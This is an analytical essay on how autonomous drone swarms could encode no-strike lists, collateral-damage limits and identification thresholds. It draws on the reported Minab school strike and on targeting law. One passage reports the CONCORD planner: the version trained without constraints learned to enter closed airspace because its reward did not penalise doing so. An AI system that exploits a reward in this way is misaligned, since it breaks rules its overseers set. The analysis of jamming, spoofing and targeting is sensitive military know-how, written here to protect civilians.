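A correct outline is not enough if the drone is wrong about where it is. Consider a truck that stands outside the clinic's wall. The drone works out the truck's position from its own, with an error that follows a normal distribution and has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 30 metres in the direction of the wall. If the drone aims at a point that it believes to be $b$ metres outside the wall, the chance that the point is really inside is

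$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a chance of 1 in 1,000, $b$ must be 3.09 standard deviations, so

$$b = 3.09 \times 30 \approx 93 \text{ metres}$$

The closed zone must therefore extend 93 metres beyond the wall. This calculation treats the wall as a long straight line and includes error in only one dimension. It also leaves out blast and fragments, which need their own margin and fall under collateral limits.

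The buffer must also allow for errors in the list. If the error in the clinic's coordinates is independent and has a standard deviation of 40 metres, the combined standard deviation is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres, and the buffer grows to about 155 metres. The chance of 1 in 1,000 applies to each attack separately, so over 20 independent attacks at the edge of such zones, the chance that at least one crosses a line is about 2 per cent.

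The buffer must be larger still when satellite navigation is jammed. A drone that loses the satellite signal can estimate its position from its own movements, but small errors build up over time. If the standard deviation of the position error starts at 30 metres and grows by 10 metres a minute, it reaches 100 metres after seven minutes, and the buffer must be 309 metres. For a square clinic with sides of 40 metres, the closed area grows from about 4 hectares to 35. In a town with several clinics and schools, the zones would soon overlap and leave little open to attack. Comparing camera images with a stored map can reduce the drift, if the landscape has enough recognisable features.

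The software should recalculate the buffer during the flight, because a fixed buffer of 93 metres would be too narrow when jamming makes the position least certain. With a position error of 100 metres, it would allow a crossing about 18 per cent of the time.

Spoofing, the sending of false satellite signals, causes a different problem because it can shift every position estimate in the same direction. If it makes the truck appear 60 metres farther from the clinic than it is, a 93-metre buffer leaves a real margin of only 33 metres. The chance of crossing the line rises from 0.1 to about 14 per cent. The drones can't reliably catch the error by comparing positions, since the same false signal may have affected them all.

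### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in Minab, a city in the country's south-east. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The reported weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and officers had prepared the target coordinates. Although this was not a swarm attack, it shows what can happen when a weapon receives accurate coordinates for a building whose record is years out of date.

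According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Air Force Times, the school building once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school had also been online for years, according to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

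The evidence on the target data comes from people familiar with the US military's investigation. The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had reached a preliminary finding of American responsibility, according to Airwars. Officers at US Central Command had reportedly created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July, lawmakers were still demanding that the Pentagon publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump, who said he had not read the report, told reporters, "I don't think it was us". Outdated target data is the best-supported explanation, but it rests on a preliminary finding that the public knows only through the press.

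Much less is known about the no-strike list. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people preparing targets did not know. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes a missed note about the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that officials knew the no-strike list was out of date and that staff cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating it. His account concerns the list as a whole, and none of these reports establishes whether the school was on it.

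Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), though this remains an allegation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, a legal conclusion that depends on the reported findings being correct. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people.

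Under the 2015 instruction, the school would have qualified for protection even without the wall. The instruction directs staff to record a protected object inside a base as a separate facility, and to assume that it serves a protected function unless they confirm otherwise. Images used to estimate collateral damage should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but a footnote explains that this limit sets no standard for refreshing the database. A planner could therefore follow the rule on images and still work from an old description of the building. Semafor notes that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

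The instruction also requires commands to compare the no-strike list with the target list. This comparison can find an object that appears on both, but it will miss a school whose only record describes it as part of a base. Software that perfectly enforced the no-strike list as a hard constraint would miss it too. The school stood less than 100 yards (91 metres) from the naval installation, so even with correct data, a closed zone with a 93-metre buffer would have put part of the base off limits to strikes.

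### Lists that go out of date in flight

Corrections to the no-strike list travel by radio, so a drone that has lost its link keeps the version from its last contact. That version will not include a clinic set up in a tent after the link was lost.

Suppose that the part of the list covering the swarm's area changes once every ten days on average, at random times. The chance that a drone has missed at least one change after $t$ days without contact is

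$$1 - e^{-t/10}$$

The chance of a missed change is 2.5 per cent after six hours and 26 per cent after three days. An expiry time limits that risk by withdrawing the drone's permission to attack after a set period. If the commander accepts a 1 per cent chance of a missed change, the list must expire after about 2.4 hours. The rate of such changes is hard to estimate, and it probably rises during heavy fighting, when people flee, hospitals relocate and schools become shelters.

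When a no-strike list has not been confirmed recently, its prohibitions should stay in force and the permission to attack should lapse. Many computer systems delete expired records. If a no-strike entry were deleted this way, a clinic would become open to attack because nobody had recently confirmed that it was a clinic.

The time limit also has to run from the date each target record was last verified, because a file loaded this morning may contain a description that someone last checked ten years ago. An expiry time on the file would not have caught the kind of error reported in Minab, but a verification date on each record could have. The software could then refuse any target whose record has not been verified within a set period. Vehicles that the drones find themselves have no such record, so the software would need a recent check of the surrounding area.

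Under default refusal, the software forbids all attacks except those in areas or against objects that someone has cleared, whereas a no-strike list usually allows attacks everywhere outside closed zones. A new clinic that nobody has heard of is then safe as long as it stands outside the cleared areas. The protection fails if someone has cleared the wrong building. Default refusal also has a military drawback, since an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the swarm until its permissions expire. A commander who finds this risk too high may extend the expiry time, but that also lengthens the period in which the facts can change without the swarm being updated.

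If one drone received a new closed zone just before the link failed, it could pass the zone on to any drones it could still reach, and each could add it at once. The drones should remove an entry only with proof that the commander ordered it. Otherwise, an enemy who captured one drone could use it to delete the clinic's entry from the others' lists, leaving the clinic open to attack.

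## Collateral limits as thresholds, prices and shared budgets

No-strike lists protect particular places, but most civilians near a target are in unlisted homes, shops and streets. When forces attack a lawful target, these people depend on the attacker's precautions and on the rule of proportionality, part of which a collateral limit expresses as a number.

### Why proportionality is not a number

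Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not joined the treaty, but the same rule binds it as customary law. Whether an attack is lawful under this rule depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on the harm it actually causes.

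The article gives no ratio of deaths to advantage. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the law has no objective standard for excessive harm and leaves armed forces to work out where the limit lies. Civilian harm and military advantage also have no common unit. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting of about 20 military, academic and government experts, who agreed that destroying the same tank can bring a large advantage in one conflict and a small one in another. The amount of civilian harm that the law permits therefore varies too, even though nearly all of the experts thought that every civilian life counts equally.

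The civilian side also combines different kinds of harm. The experts ranked lives above property, but they disagreed about whether very serious property damage could ever outweigh a single death. Some had seen armed forces give radically different answers to the same hypothetical case.

A fixed limit can be too permissive for some targets and too strict for others. Two expected deaths would probably be excessive for a supply truck, but perhaps not for a launcher about to fire on a city. Software still needs a figure for the harm and a rule for using it.

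### Estimating the harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on no-strike lists also sets out the American method for estimating collateral damage. The method has five levels: an initial analysis, a general analysis for precision-guided munitions, an analysis of weapon choice, a refined analysis, and an estimate of casualties.

The analyst looks for civilians and protected objects within the weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance at which it could still harm them. If there are any, planners try to remove the danger. According to Just Security, they may delay the fuse so that the bomb explodes inside a building and the walls contain the blast, attack from a direction that sends fragments away from civilians, or aim off-centre. If people are still at risk, the analyst estimates how many the strike may kill or injure.

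The casualty estimate uses tables of population density and casualty factors for different munitions. Suppose the warhead in the running example affects 200 square metres of street around the launcher and kills one in ten of the people there. At midday, with one person per 40 square metres, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.1, or 0.5. At night, with a tenth as many people, it is 0.05.

A swarm could carry a stored collateral estimate for each target or the tables needed to recalculate it. A stored estimate may be wrong if the drones arrive at noon instead of midnight, and there is none for a vehicle they discover in flight. Tables are more flexible, but they give only averages. American planners must replace the standard figures when current intelligence gives a better estimate, so a drone that cannot recognise a crowd cannot fully apply their method. The law also requires attackers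 to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. Gisel's experts applied this rule to a pilot who finds more civilians than expected on arrival.

The experts also stressed that a damage estimate is not a proportionality assessment, because it covers only civilian harm. Some armed forces use a matrix that rates both harm and advantage as low, medium or high, or assigns them numbers. An attack with low advantage and high harm is immediately judged excessive, while other combinations go to a more senior commander. This is closer to a utility function than a casualty figure alone, but the experts wanted it to support commanders' decisions, not replace them.

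### Casualty cut-off values

The best-known figure of this kind is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher-level approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved.

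The cut-off value thus determined who made the decision, and strikes above it could still go ahead. A strike below it was not automatically lawful, since even one expected death can be excessive if the target hardly matters. Gisel records that the cut-off values used by various armed forces fell in later conflicts from double to single digits, and sometimes to zero. In some coalitions, when one country would have needed higher approval for a mission, a country without such a procedure flew it instead.

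If a swarm without a link treats the cut-off as a ban, it will refuse strikes that a senior commander might have approved. Such strikes were approved more than 50 times in Iraq. If the swarm ignores the cut-off, it will carry out the most harmful strikes without the review that the order required. A ban is the more cautious substitute, but it is stricter than the commander's order.

Little is public about the figures US forces use now. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, after using them against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Just Security reports that the authority to approve a strike still depends on levels of tolerated civilian casualties set in the rules of engagement. Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* notes that the current edition of the main US targeting doctrine is not public.

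The US institutions that work on civilian harm have shrunk. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that parts of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had stopped funding a data platform for civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the staff. The department may therefore fail to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. An annual report by the DoW (2026) adds that a final decision on the programme's future was still pending at the end of the 2025 fiscal year. These findings suggest that fewer people are available to check the estimates behind casualty thresholds, though they don't show whether any threshold has changed.

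The most detailed recent figures come from press reports on Israel's war in Gaza. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The newspaper said the limit in earlier conflicts with Hamas had often been zero and had rarely reached ten. Intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The Israeli military told The New York Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October but that its forces followed the law.

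The New York Times also described an order of 8 October that capped the number of civilians endangered at 500 per day. The military lifted this cap two days later. Without a daily cap, a limit of 20 civilians per strike does not bound the total, and 50 strikes at that limit would endanger 1,000 people in a day.

### Thresholds and prices

Let $g$ be the gain from a strike, in the same points as the bid values, and $h$ the number of civilian deaths to expect from it. A threshold $H$ allows the strike only if

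$$h \le H$$

whatever the gain. A price $\lambda$ is a penalty for each expected death, which gives the strike a score of

$$g - \lambda h$$

In the running example, the launcher is worth 9, so the first drone sent there gains 5.4. The strike has 0.5 expected civilian deaths, so at a price of λ points per death its score is 5.4 − 0.5λ, which is positive if λ is below 10.8. If that strike were the only one available, it would go ahead at a price of 10 but not 11. Because the radar is worth 10 points, a price of 10 treats one civilian death as cancelling the destruction of the radar. An officer who would never accept that trade-off if it were stated in words might still set the price at 10.

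The turning point is lower when the swarm has other targets to attack. Suppose the launcher is worth 10, the radar 9 and the truck 1. Each drone that attacks the launcher adds 0.5 expected deaths, while attacks on the radar and truck endanger no civilians. The swarm would then choose as follows.

| Price per expected death | Drones sent to radar, launcher, truck | Expected deaths | Total gain before the price |
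|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.0 | 15.96 |
| Between 2.4 and 9.6 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 14.76 |
| Above 9.6 | 3, 0, 1 | 0 | 9.96 |

The drone leaves the launcher alone at any price above 9.6, rather than 10.8, because it could gain 0.6 by attacking the truck without endangering a civilian. If the truck drives away, the launcher is worth attacking again at a price of 10.

A threshold can produce results that seem odd given that the law compares harm with advantage. A limit of 0.5 expected deaths allows a strike on the truck that gains 0.6 points with 0.5 expected deaths, but forbids a strike on the radar that gains 6 points with 0.6. A price of 8 points per expected death reverses both decisions, since the truck would score −3.4 and the radar 1.2. At that price, however, a strike that gains 60 points would be allowed with up to 7.5 expected deaths.

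A designer can use a price to weigh civilian harm against the gain from a strike, and a threshold to enforce the commander's upper limit. This combination only roughly models proportionality, because the gain in a bid may already include deductions for flying time or the risk of losing the drone, neither of which makes civilian harm more or less excessive. The price, like the penalty for attacks inside the clinic's boundary, also has to change whenever somebody rescales the target values.

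The table assumes that each attack on the launcher adds the same expected harm. When several drones attack it, later attacks may add less, because the first may have killed some of the people nearby and others may have fled. If the first attack adds 0.5 expected deaths and the second adds only 0.1, then at a price of 10 the first scores 0.4 and the second 1.16, which violates the condition of diminishing marginal gain.

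### The price inside a cap

A commander who refuses to put a price on lives may prefer to cap the expected deaths for the whole mission. With a cap of 0.5, the best allocation sends three drones to the radar and one to the launcher, for a gain of 14.76 points. Raising the cap to 1.0 would add 1.2 points, or 2.4 per expected death. Lowering it to zero would remove 4.8 points, or 9.6 per expected death. The cap therefore leads to the same allocation as any price between 2.4 and 9.6 points per expected death.

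When drones and harm can vary smoothly, this range narrows to a single number, the Lagrange multiplier of the cap. It is the extra value the swarm could gain per extra unit of expected harm allowed. A cap therefore implies a price that depends on the targets. If the launcher were worth 90 instead of 9, the same cap of 0.5 would imply a price between about 41 and 107. The commander would give up far more military value to prevent the same expected harm under the same order.

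Software designers like prices because each drone can apply one on its own, whereas a cap links the decisions of all the drones. Replacing a cap with a price can change the attack, however. Suppose a drone can attack a depot, for a gain of 4 and 1 expected death, attack a headquarters, for a gain of 10 and 2 expected deaths, or turn back. With a cap of 1.5, it attacks the depot. No price gives that result:

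- the depot beats turning back only if 4 − λ > 0, so λ must be below 4;
- the depot beats the headquarters only if 4 − λ > 10 − 2λ, so λ must be above 6.

As the price rises, the drone switches directly from attacking the headquarters to turning back. Hugh Everett examined such gaps in 1963 and proved that, despite them, any allocation that is best at some price is also best under a cap equal to the harm it causes.

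A price also doesn't limit the total number of deaths. At a price of 8 per expected death, a strike that gains 5.4 and causes 0.5 expected deaths scores 1.4. If a swarm finds 20 such targets and has enough drones, it will attack them all, causing 10 expected deaths. Each strike looks acceptable by itself, but the commander may not have intended that much harm from one mission.

International law does not settle whether harm from separate attacks should be added up. In 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in a legal grey area might together be unlawful. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor answered that lawful attacks do not become a crime just because there are many of them, as Gisel recounts. A cap on total collateral harm across a mission may therefore be stricter than the law, and it doesn't replace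 the legal test for each attack.

### Dividing one limit among four drones

A mission cap is hard to enforce when the drones cannot communicate. Suppose the limit is 2.0 expected deaths for all four drones. The safe method is to give each drone a share of 0.5 before launch, so that the total cannot exceed the cap. If one drone then finds a target but the strike would cause 0.8 expected deaths, it cannot attack, even if the other three drones do nothing and the mission total would have been only 0.8.

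The designer could instead allow each drone a strike of up to 0.8. That permits the attack, but if all four drones find such targets, the total reaches 3.2. No single limit per drone solves the problem, because any limit above 0.5 allows the swarm to exceed the cap, and any limit of 0.5 or less blocks some strikes that the cap would allow.

Unequal shares help only if planners can guess which drones will need them. Shares of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 would allow two strikes at 0.8 each, but the drones that find the targets may be the ones with 0.4 and 0. A share also disappears when its drone crashes. If four drones have equal shares of 0.5 and two crash, the survivors can use only 1.0 of the original 2.0.

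Communication solves much of this, even between two drones at a time. If the four drones split into two pairs, each pair can pool its shares to get 1.0, enough for one strike at 0.8. The swarm can then carry out two strikes for a total of 1.6, as many as it could with perfect communication.

However, the drones must pool only the shares they hold. If each pair treats the whole unspent budget of 2.0 as available, the two pairs together can spend 4.0. To transfer budget safely, the giving drone first deducts the amount from its own share, and the receiving drone adds it only when the message arrives. If jamming destroys the message, that part of the budget is lost, which may block a strike but cannot push the total over the cap. Each message also needs a unique number so that a drone that receives it twice adds the amount only once.

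A budget of expected deaths does not limit actual deaths. If deaths occur independently and average 2.0 per mission (a Poisson distribution), more than two people will die in about a third of missions, and five or more in about 5 per cent. If a drone's camera shows that a strike killed more people than expected, the software should probably treat the remaining budget as used up, and perhaps the original estimates as unreliable. Software that subtracts only the forecast deaths from the budget would continue as planned.

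### Limits on the probability of harm

Expected deaths also do not distinguish a likely small loss from an unlikely disaster. A strike with a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and a strike with a 1 per cent chance of killing 50 both have 0.5 expected deaths, so a threshold or price applied to expected deaths treats them alike.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad result rather than its average size. The 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities set a similar limit, requiring "near certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured. If near certainty means 95 per cent, the policy rules out a strike with an even chance of one death but allows one with a 1 per cent chance of 50 deaths. A commander most concerned about mass casualties would also need a constraint on the size of the loss.

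Such limits can be much tighter than they appear. Suppose the commander wants at most a 5 per cent chance that more than two civilians die during the mission. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the budget has to fall from 2.0 expected deaths to about 0.82.

Ponda, Johnson and How (2012), in *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, studied how to split one limit on risk among vehicles that plan for themselves. Their planner searches for the highest score $y$ that the team will exceed with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the risk the operator accepts. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 per cent, the team should score above $y$ at least 95 times out of 100.

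The vehicles allocate tasks with the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Before bidding, a vehicle simulates a task many times with randomly drawn speeds and task durations. It sorts the scores and bids the one at its own risk level. With 1,000 simulations and a risk of 5 per cent, it bids the 50th lowest score.

The risk level for each vehicle should not be the same as the level for the team, because one vehicle's bad luck may coincide with another's good luck. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, vehicle $i$ should use

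$$\varepsilon_i = \Phi\left(C\,\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\right), \qquad C = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the vehicle's score and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used above for the width of closed zones. For four identical drones, $C$ is one half. A team risk of 5 per cent then allows each drone a risk of about 20.5 per cent. If each used 5 per cent, the team's real risk would be only about 0.05 per cent, and it would turn down useful tasks for no reason.

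Ponda and colleagues found this effect in simulations with six vehicles and 60 tasks. Without the adjustment, the team took much less risk than the operator allowed and scored lower. The adjusted team did about as well as a central planner that added tasks one at a time. In *Risk allocation strategies for distributed chance-constrained task allocation*, Ponda, Johnson and How later proposed several ways to divide the risk in teams of identical or different vehicles.

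The 2012 method limits the risk of a poor mission score and has no term for civilian harm. Its only hard constraint is that no two vehicles take the same task. A limit on civilian deaths is an uncertain constraint, a kind the researchers leave aside as "typically much harder to deal with".

Applying the formula to civilian harm could be disastrous. Suppose the order is to keep the chance of any civilian death during the mission below 5 per cent. A death caused by one drone still counts if the others kill nobody, so the risks add up, and each of the four drones can accept only about 1.25 per cent. If a designer gave each drone the 20.5 per cent from the formula, the chance of at least one death would be about 60 per cent.

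The assumption of independence also matters, because the four drones may all rely on the same population table. If the table gives the wrong hour for a market, all four estimates will be too low. In the original problem of mission scores, such shared errors would raise the team's risk from 5 to as much as 20.5 per cent. A share of 1.25 per cent per drone is safer here, because the combined chance of harm cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, 5 per cent, however the errors are linked. The method still fails if the individual probabilities are wrong.

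### Limits that hold only on average

Even a correctly enforced limit can mislead if it applies to an average over different situations. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) tested this in a commercial wargame simulator in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*. Their software, CONCORD, plans strikes by crewed aircraft and does not control a swarm. In a single decision, it either keeps the aircraft on the ground or chooses their routes, weapons, timing of attacks on air defences, use of decoys, and when to turn back.

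The software learns by trying plans and receiving a reward for each simulated mission:

$$R = 0.40S + 0.35V - 0.10E - 0.08\min(U/u^*, 1) - 0.05F + 0.02T$$

Here $S$ is the share of target value destroyed, weighted by priority, and $V$ is the share of crewed aircraft that survive. $E$ is the share of the mission that crewed aircraft spend within range of working air defences, $U$ is the number of expendable aircraft lost compared with a budget $u^*$, and $F$ is the share of fuel used. $T$ is 1 if the aircraft release their weapons on time and 0 otherwise. The researchers call the weights a modelling choice and fixed them before the experiments.

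These weights also determine how much target value offsets the loss of an aircraft. In a package of four aircraft, losing one reduces the reward by 0.35 ÷ 4, or 0.0875, as much as failing to destroy about 22 per cent of the target value. Few air commanders would accept that exchange, so the researchers added three limits. A mission violates them if fewer than 90 per cent of the crewed aircraft survive, if a surviving crewed aircraft returns with less than 15 per cent of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft enters airspace closed by the rules of engagement. Because each mission has only four or six crewed aircraft, losing one violates the survival limit. Neither the limits nor the reward account for civilian casualties.

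Bagci and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "constraint". Software can check some limits before the flight, such as whether a planned route crosses closed airspace. For limits that depend on chance, the software can keep the rate of violations low either on average over all scenarios or in every scenario.

They illustrate the difference with two equally likely situations, A and B, and a tolerated violation rate of 5 per cent. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 in either situation and never breaks a limit in A, but breaks one 10 per cent of the time in B. Doing nothing earns 0.3. If the 5 per cent applies to the average across both situations, the cautious plan is allowed in both and earns 0.8. If it applies to each situation separately, the software must do nothing in B, and the average reward drops to 0.55.

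The experiment used five scenarios, including an attack on an air base, a flight over open sea and a strike beside a closed border. The researchers trained seven versions of the software on 8,000 simulated missions each, repeated the training three times, and tested every result on 200 new missions per scenario. The tolerated violation rate was again 5 per cent.

The version without constraints earned the highest reward, 0.686, but violated a limit in 44 per cent of its test missions. Of its 1,325 violations, 1,000 were flights into closed airspace. The reward had no penalty for entering closed airspace, and the forbidden routes scored slightly better. In the closed-border scenario, avoiding the forbidden zone lowered the reward by only about 0.035. When a utility function leaves out a rule, even a small gain in reward is enough to favour breaking it.

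In two of the other versions, the average hid a bad scenario. They broke a limit in 3.4 and 3.9 per cent of their test missions, both within the 5 per cent level, but all of these violations fell in a single scenario, where the rates were 17.0 and 19.5 per cent. Both versions had learned under a limit on the average violation rate. One used a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty on violations that rises during training while the rate is too high and falls when it is low enough.

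HardNet-PPO, the paper's own method, was the only one to stay within 5 per cent in every scenario and training run, both for the plan it recommended and for alternatives drawn from the same software. It predicts each plan's risk and removes plans that look too dangerous. With recommended plans, it violated a limit in 16 of 3,000 test missions and earned 0.574, close to the 0.581 of the best constrained alternative. Standing down every time would have earned 0.340.

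That safety record partly reflects missions that never attacked. In two scenarios, effective plans existed that broke no limits in testing, but the constrained versions usually failed to find them and stood down. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a plan's true violation rate is at most 5 per cent takes 59 trials without a violation, and showing that it is at most 1 in 1,000 takes nearly 3,000. When a violation means a dead civilian, only a simulator can supply that many trials, and its results are only as accurate as its model of where civilians are.

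A collateral limit averaged across missions can hide harm, as the 5 per cent average did. Suppose an order allows an average of 0.2 expected deaths per mission. Nine missions over empty desert with no expected deaths would allow a tenth over a town with 2.0. The ten missions would meet the order, but all the expected deaths would be in the town. A commander who wants to protect the town needs a limit for that mission, and the software must be set to apply the right limit before the drones lose their link.

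## Engagement criteria as identification thresholds

A collateral limit protects the people near a target but does not address whether the drone has identified the target correctly. Engagement criteria govern that identification. The usual American standard, positive identification, requires "reasonable certainty", which must be expressed as a number for software to apply it.

### How certain is reasonably certain?

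Under Additional Protocol I, attackers who are in doubt about a person's status must treat that person as a civilian. They must also presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Soldiers almost always have some doubt, so lawyers do not read the rule as forbidding every attack made with any doubt. The treaty's negotiators never settled how much doubt is too much (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019, *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*). Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt", and does not let it override a commander's duty to protect troops. The 2023 revision of the US law of war manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Articles of War points out that the revision sets no standard for overcoming the presumption.

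US forces adopted positive identification for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Schmitt and Schauss think the word "positive" misleads soldiers by suggesting a fixed threshold, when the certainty the law requires depends on the circumstances. Governments can require more certainty than the law does. The 2013 counterterrorism policy required "near certainty" about the target, but later guidance under President Trump reportedly required only "reasonable certainty", according to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*.

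Legal scholars have proposed ways to make the standard more precise. Geoffrey Corn borrows from American search law, in which the police need stronger evidence for more intrusive searches. He would accept "reasonable suspicion" for military equipment in a conventional battle but require more for a building that civilians normally use, and still more for a civilian suspected of fighting. Adil Haque sets a higher minimum, a reasonable belief backed by evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against it. None of these standards specifies a percentage, so whoever sets the software's threshold at 0.9 must choose that number without guidance from them.

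### Base rates

An image classifier typically gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for each label, such as "launcher". The engagement criterion is then a threshold that an object's score must exceed before a drone may attack it. How often the label is right depends on both the classifier and the base rate, which is the share of launchers among the vehicles the drones examine.

Suppose that at the chosen threshold the software labels 95 per cent of real launchers as launchers, along with 2 per cent of other vehicles. In an area with 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers, it will on average label 47.5 launchers correctly and 19 other vehicles wrongly. An object labelled a launcher is therefore a launcher 71 per cent of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the software labels 9.5 correctly and 19.8 wrongly, and the label is right 32 per cent of the time. In general,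 with detection rate $d$, false alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$, the chance that the label is right is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f(1-b)}$$

The order and the software are the same in both areas, but about three in ten labels are wrong in the first and two in three in the second. A commander who approved the threshold after trials in the first area would not know the error rate in the second. To make the label correct 90 per cent of the time without missing more launchers, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.56 per cent in the first area and 0.11 per cent in the second.

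A classifier's score can hide this problem because it looks like a probability. Suppose engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, and that in this mix a score of 0.95 means a 95 per cent chance of a launcher. A launcher is then 19 times as likely as another vehicle to receive that score. If 5 vehicles in 100 are launchers, the odds before seeing the score are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 19 gives even odds, or a 50 per cent chance of a launcher. If 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the chance is 16 per cent.

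The software can correct for the base rate, but planners have to estimate that rate from intelligence, and the enemy can change it by moving launchers away or putting out decoys. If planners enter 5 in 100 and the true rate is 1 in 100, an object that the software rates as 90 per cent likely to be a launcher is only about 63 per cent likely to be one. The drones may be unable to detect the error, because that would require data on which of their identifications were wrong.

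### What a threshold implies about a wrong attack

Let a correct attack be worth $B$ points, let a wrong one cost $C$, and let $q$ be the chance that the identification is correct. If the alternative is to do nothing, attacking scores better when

$$qB > (1-q)\,C$$

The two sides are equal at the threshold, which gives

$$C = \frac{q}{1-q}\,B$$

If a correct attack on the launcher is worth 9, a threshold of 90 per cent implies a penalty of 81 for a wrong attack, or nine times as much. The implied penalty is 9 at a threshold of 50 per cent and 891 at 99 per cent. Every threshold below 100 per cent implies a finite penalty, and at 100 per cent the drones would never attack.

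Like a cap on expected deaths, an identification threshold implies a trade-off between a target's value and the harm of a mistaken strike, even if the commander never meant to set one. Calculating that trade-off can show that the commander would reject the threshold. With the values 10, 9 and 1 from the running example, using one threshold for all targets has a strange consequence.

| Target and value of a correct attack | Cost of a wrong attack implied by a 90% threshold | Threshold implied by a fixed cost of 81 |
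|---|---|---|
| Radar, 10 | 90 | 89.0% |
| Launcher, 9 | 81 | 90.0% |
| Truck, 1 | 9 | 98.8% |

With a fixed threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty for killing a family in a van is 90 points if the drone mistook the van for a radar, but 9 points if it mistook the van for a supply truck. The deaths are equally bad in both cases, so a fixed penalty makes more sense than a fixed threshold. It also requires much more certainty before the drone attacks a suspected supply truck.

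Schmitt and Schauss reach the same conclusion about the law. In their view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and they express the comparison as

$$V_{DE} \cdot P_{DE} > V_{UH} \cdot P_{UH}$$

The left side is the value of the desired effect times the probability of achieving it, and the right side is the value of the unintended harm times its probability. The probability of the desired effect is the product of the chance that the identification is correct, the chance that the weapon destroys the target, and the strength of the link between that destruction and the effect the commander wants. Killing an insurgent leader, for example, achieves little if a capable deputy takes over the next day.

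The formula also exposes an error in the simple threshold. A warhead may have a 0.6 chance of destroying a launcher but a 0.9 chance of killing the people in an unarmoured van. If a correct attack has a utility of 9 and a wrong one has a utility of −81, the required confidence rises from 90 to about 93 per cent.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formula mechanically, because nobody can state the value of an attack's effect mathematically, but a swarm's designer has to use it that way. Haque would also dispute the balance itself, because he holds that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one who goes on to kill. On his view, the certainty required should rise quickly as the target becomes less important. A designer could represent this with a higher $C$, but would have to keep Haque's minimum of reasonable belief as a hard constraint, since no target is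 valuable enough to justify an attack below it.

Identification confidence has to act as a threshold, or be paired with a penalty for wrong attacks, to work as an engagement criterion. Multiplying each target's value by that confidence is not enough. Suppose confidence is 100 per cent for the radar and the truck but only 30 per cent for the launcher. The first drone sent to the suspected launcher would still add 0.6 × 0.3 × 9, or 1.62 points. A third drone at the radar or a first at the truck would add less, so the swarm would attack an object that is probably not a launcher.

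### A cap on attacks against false targets

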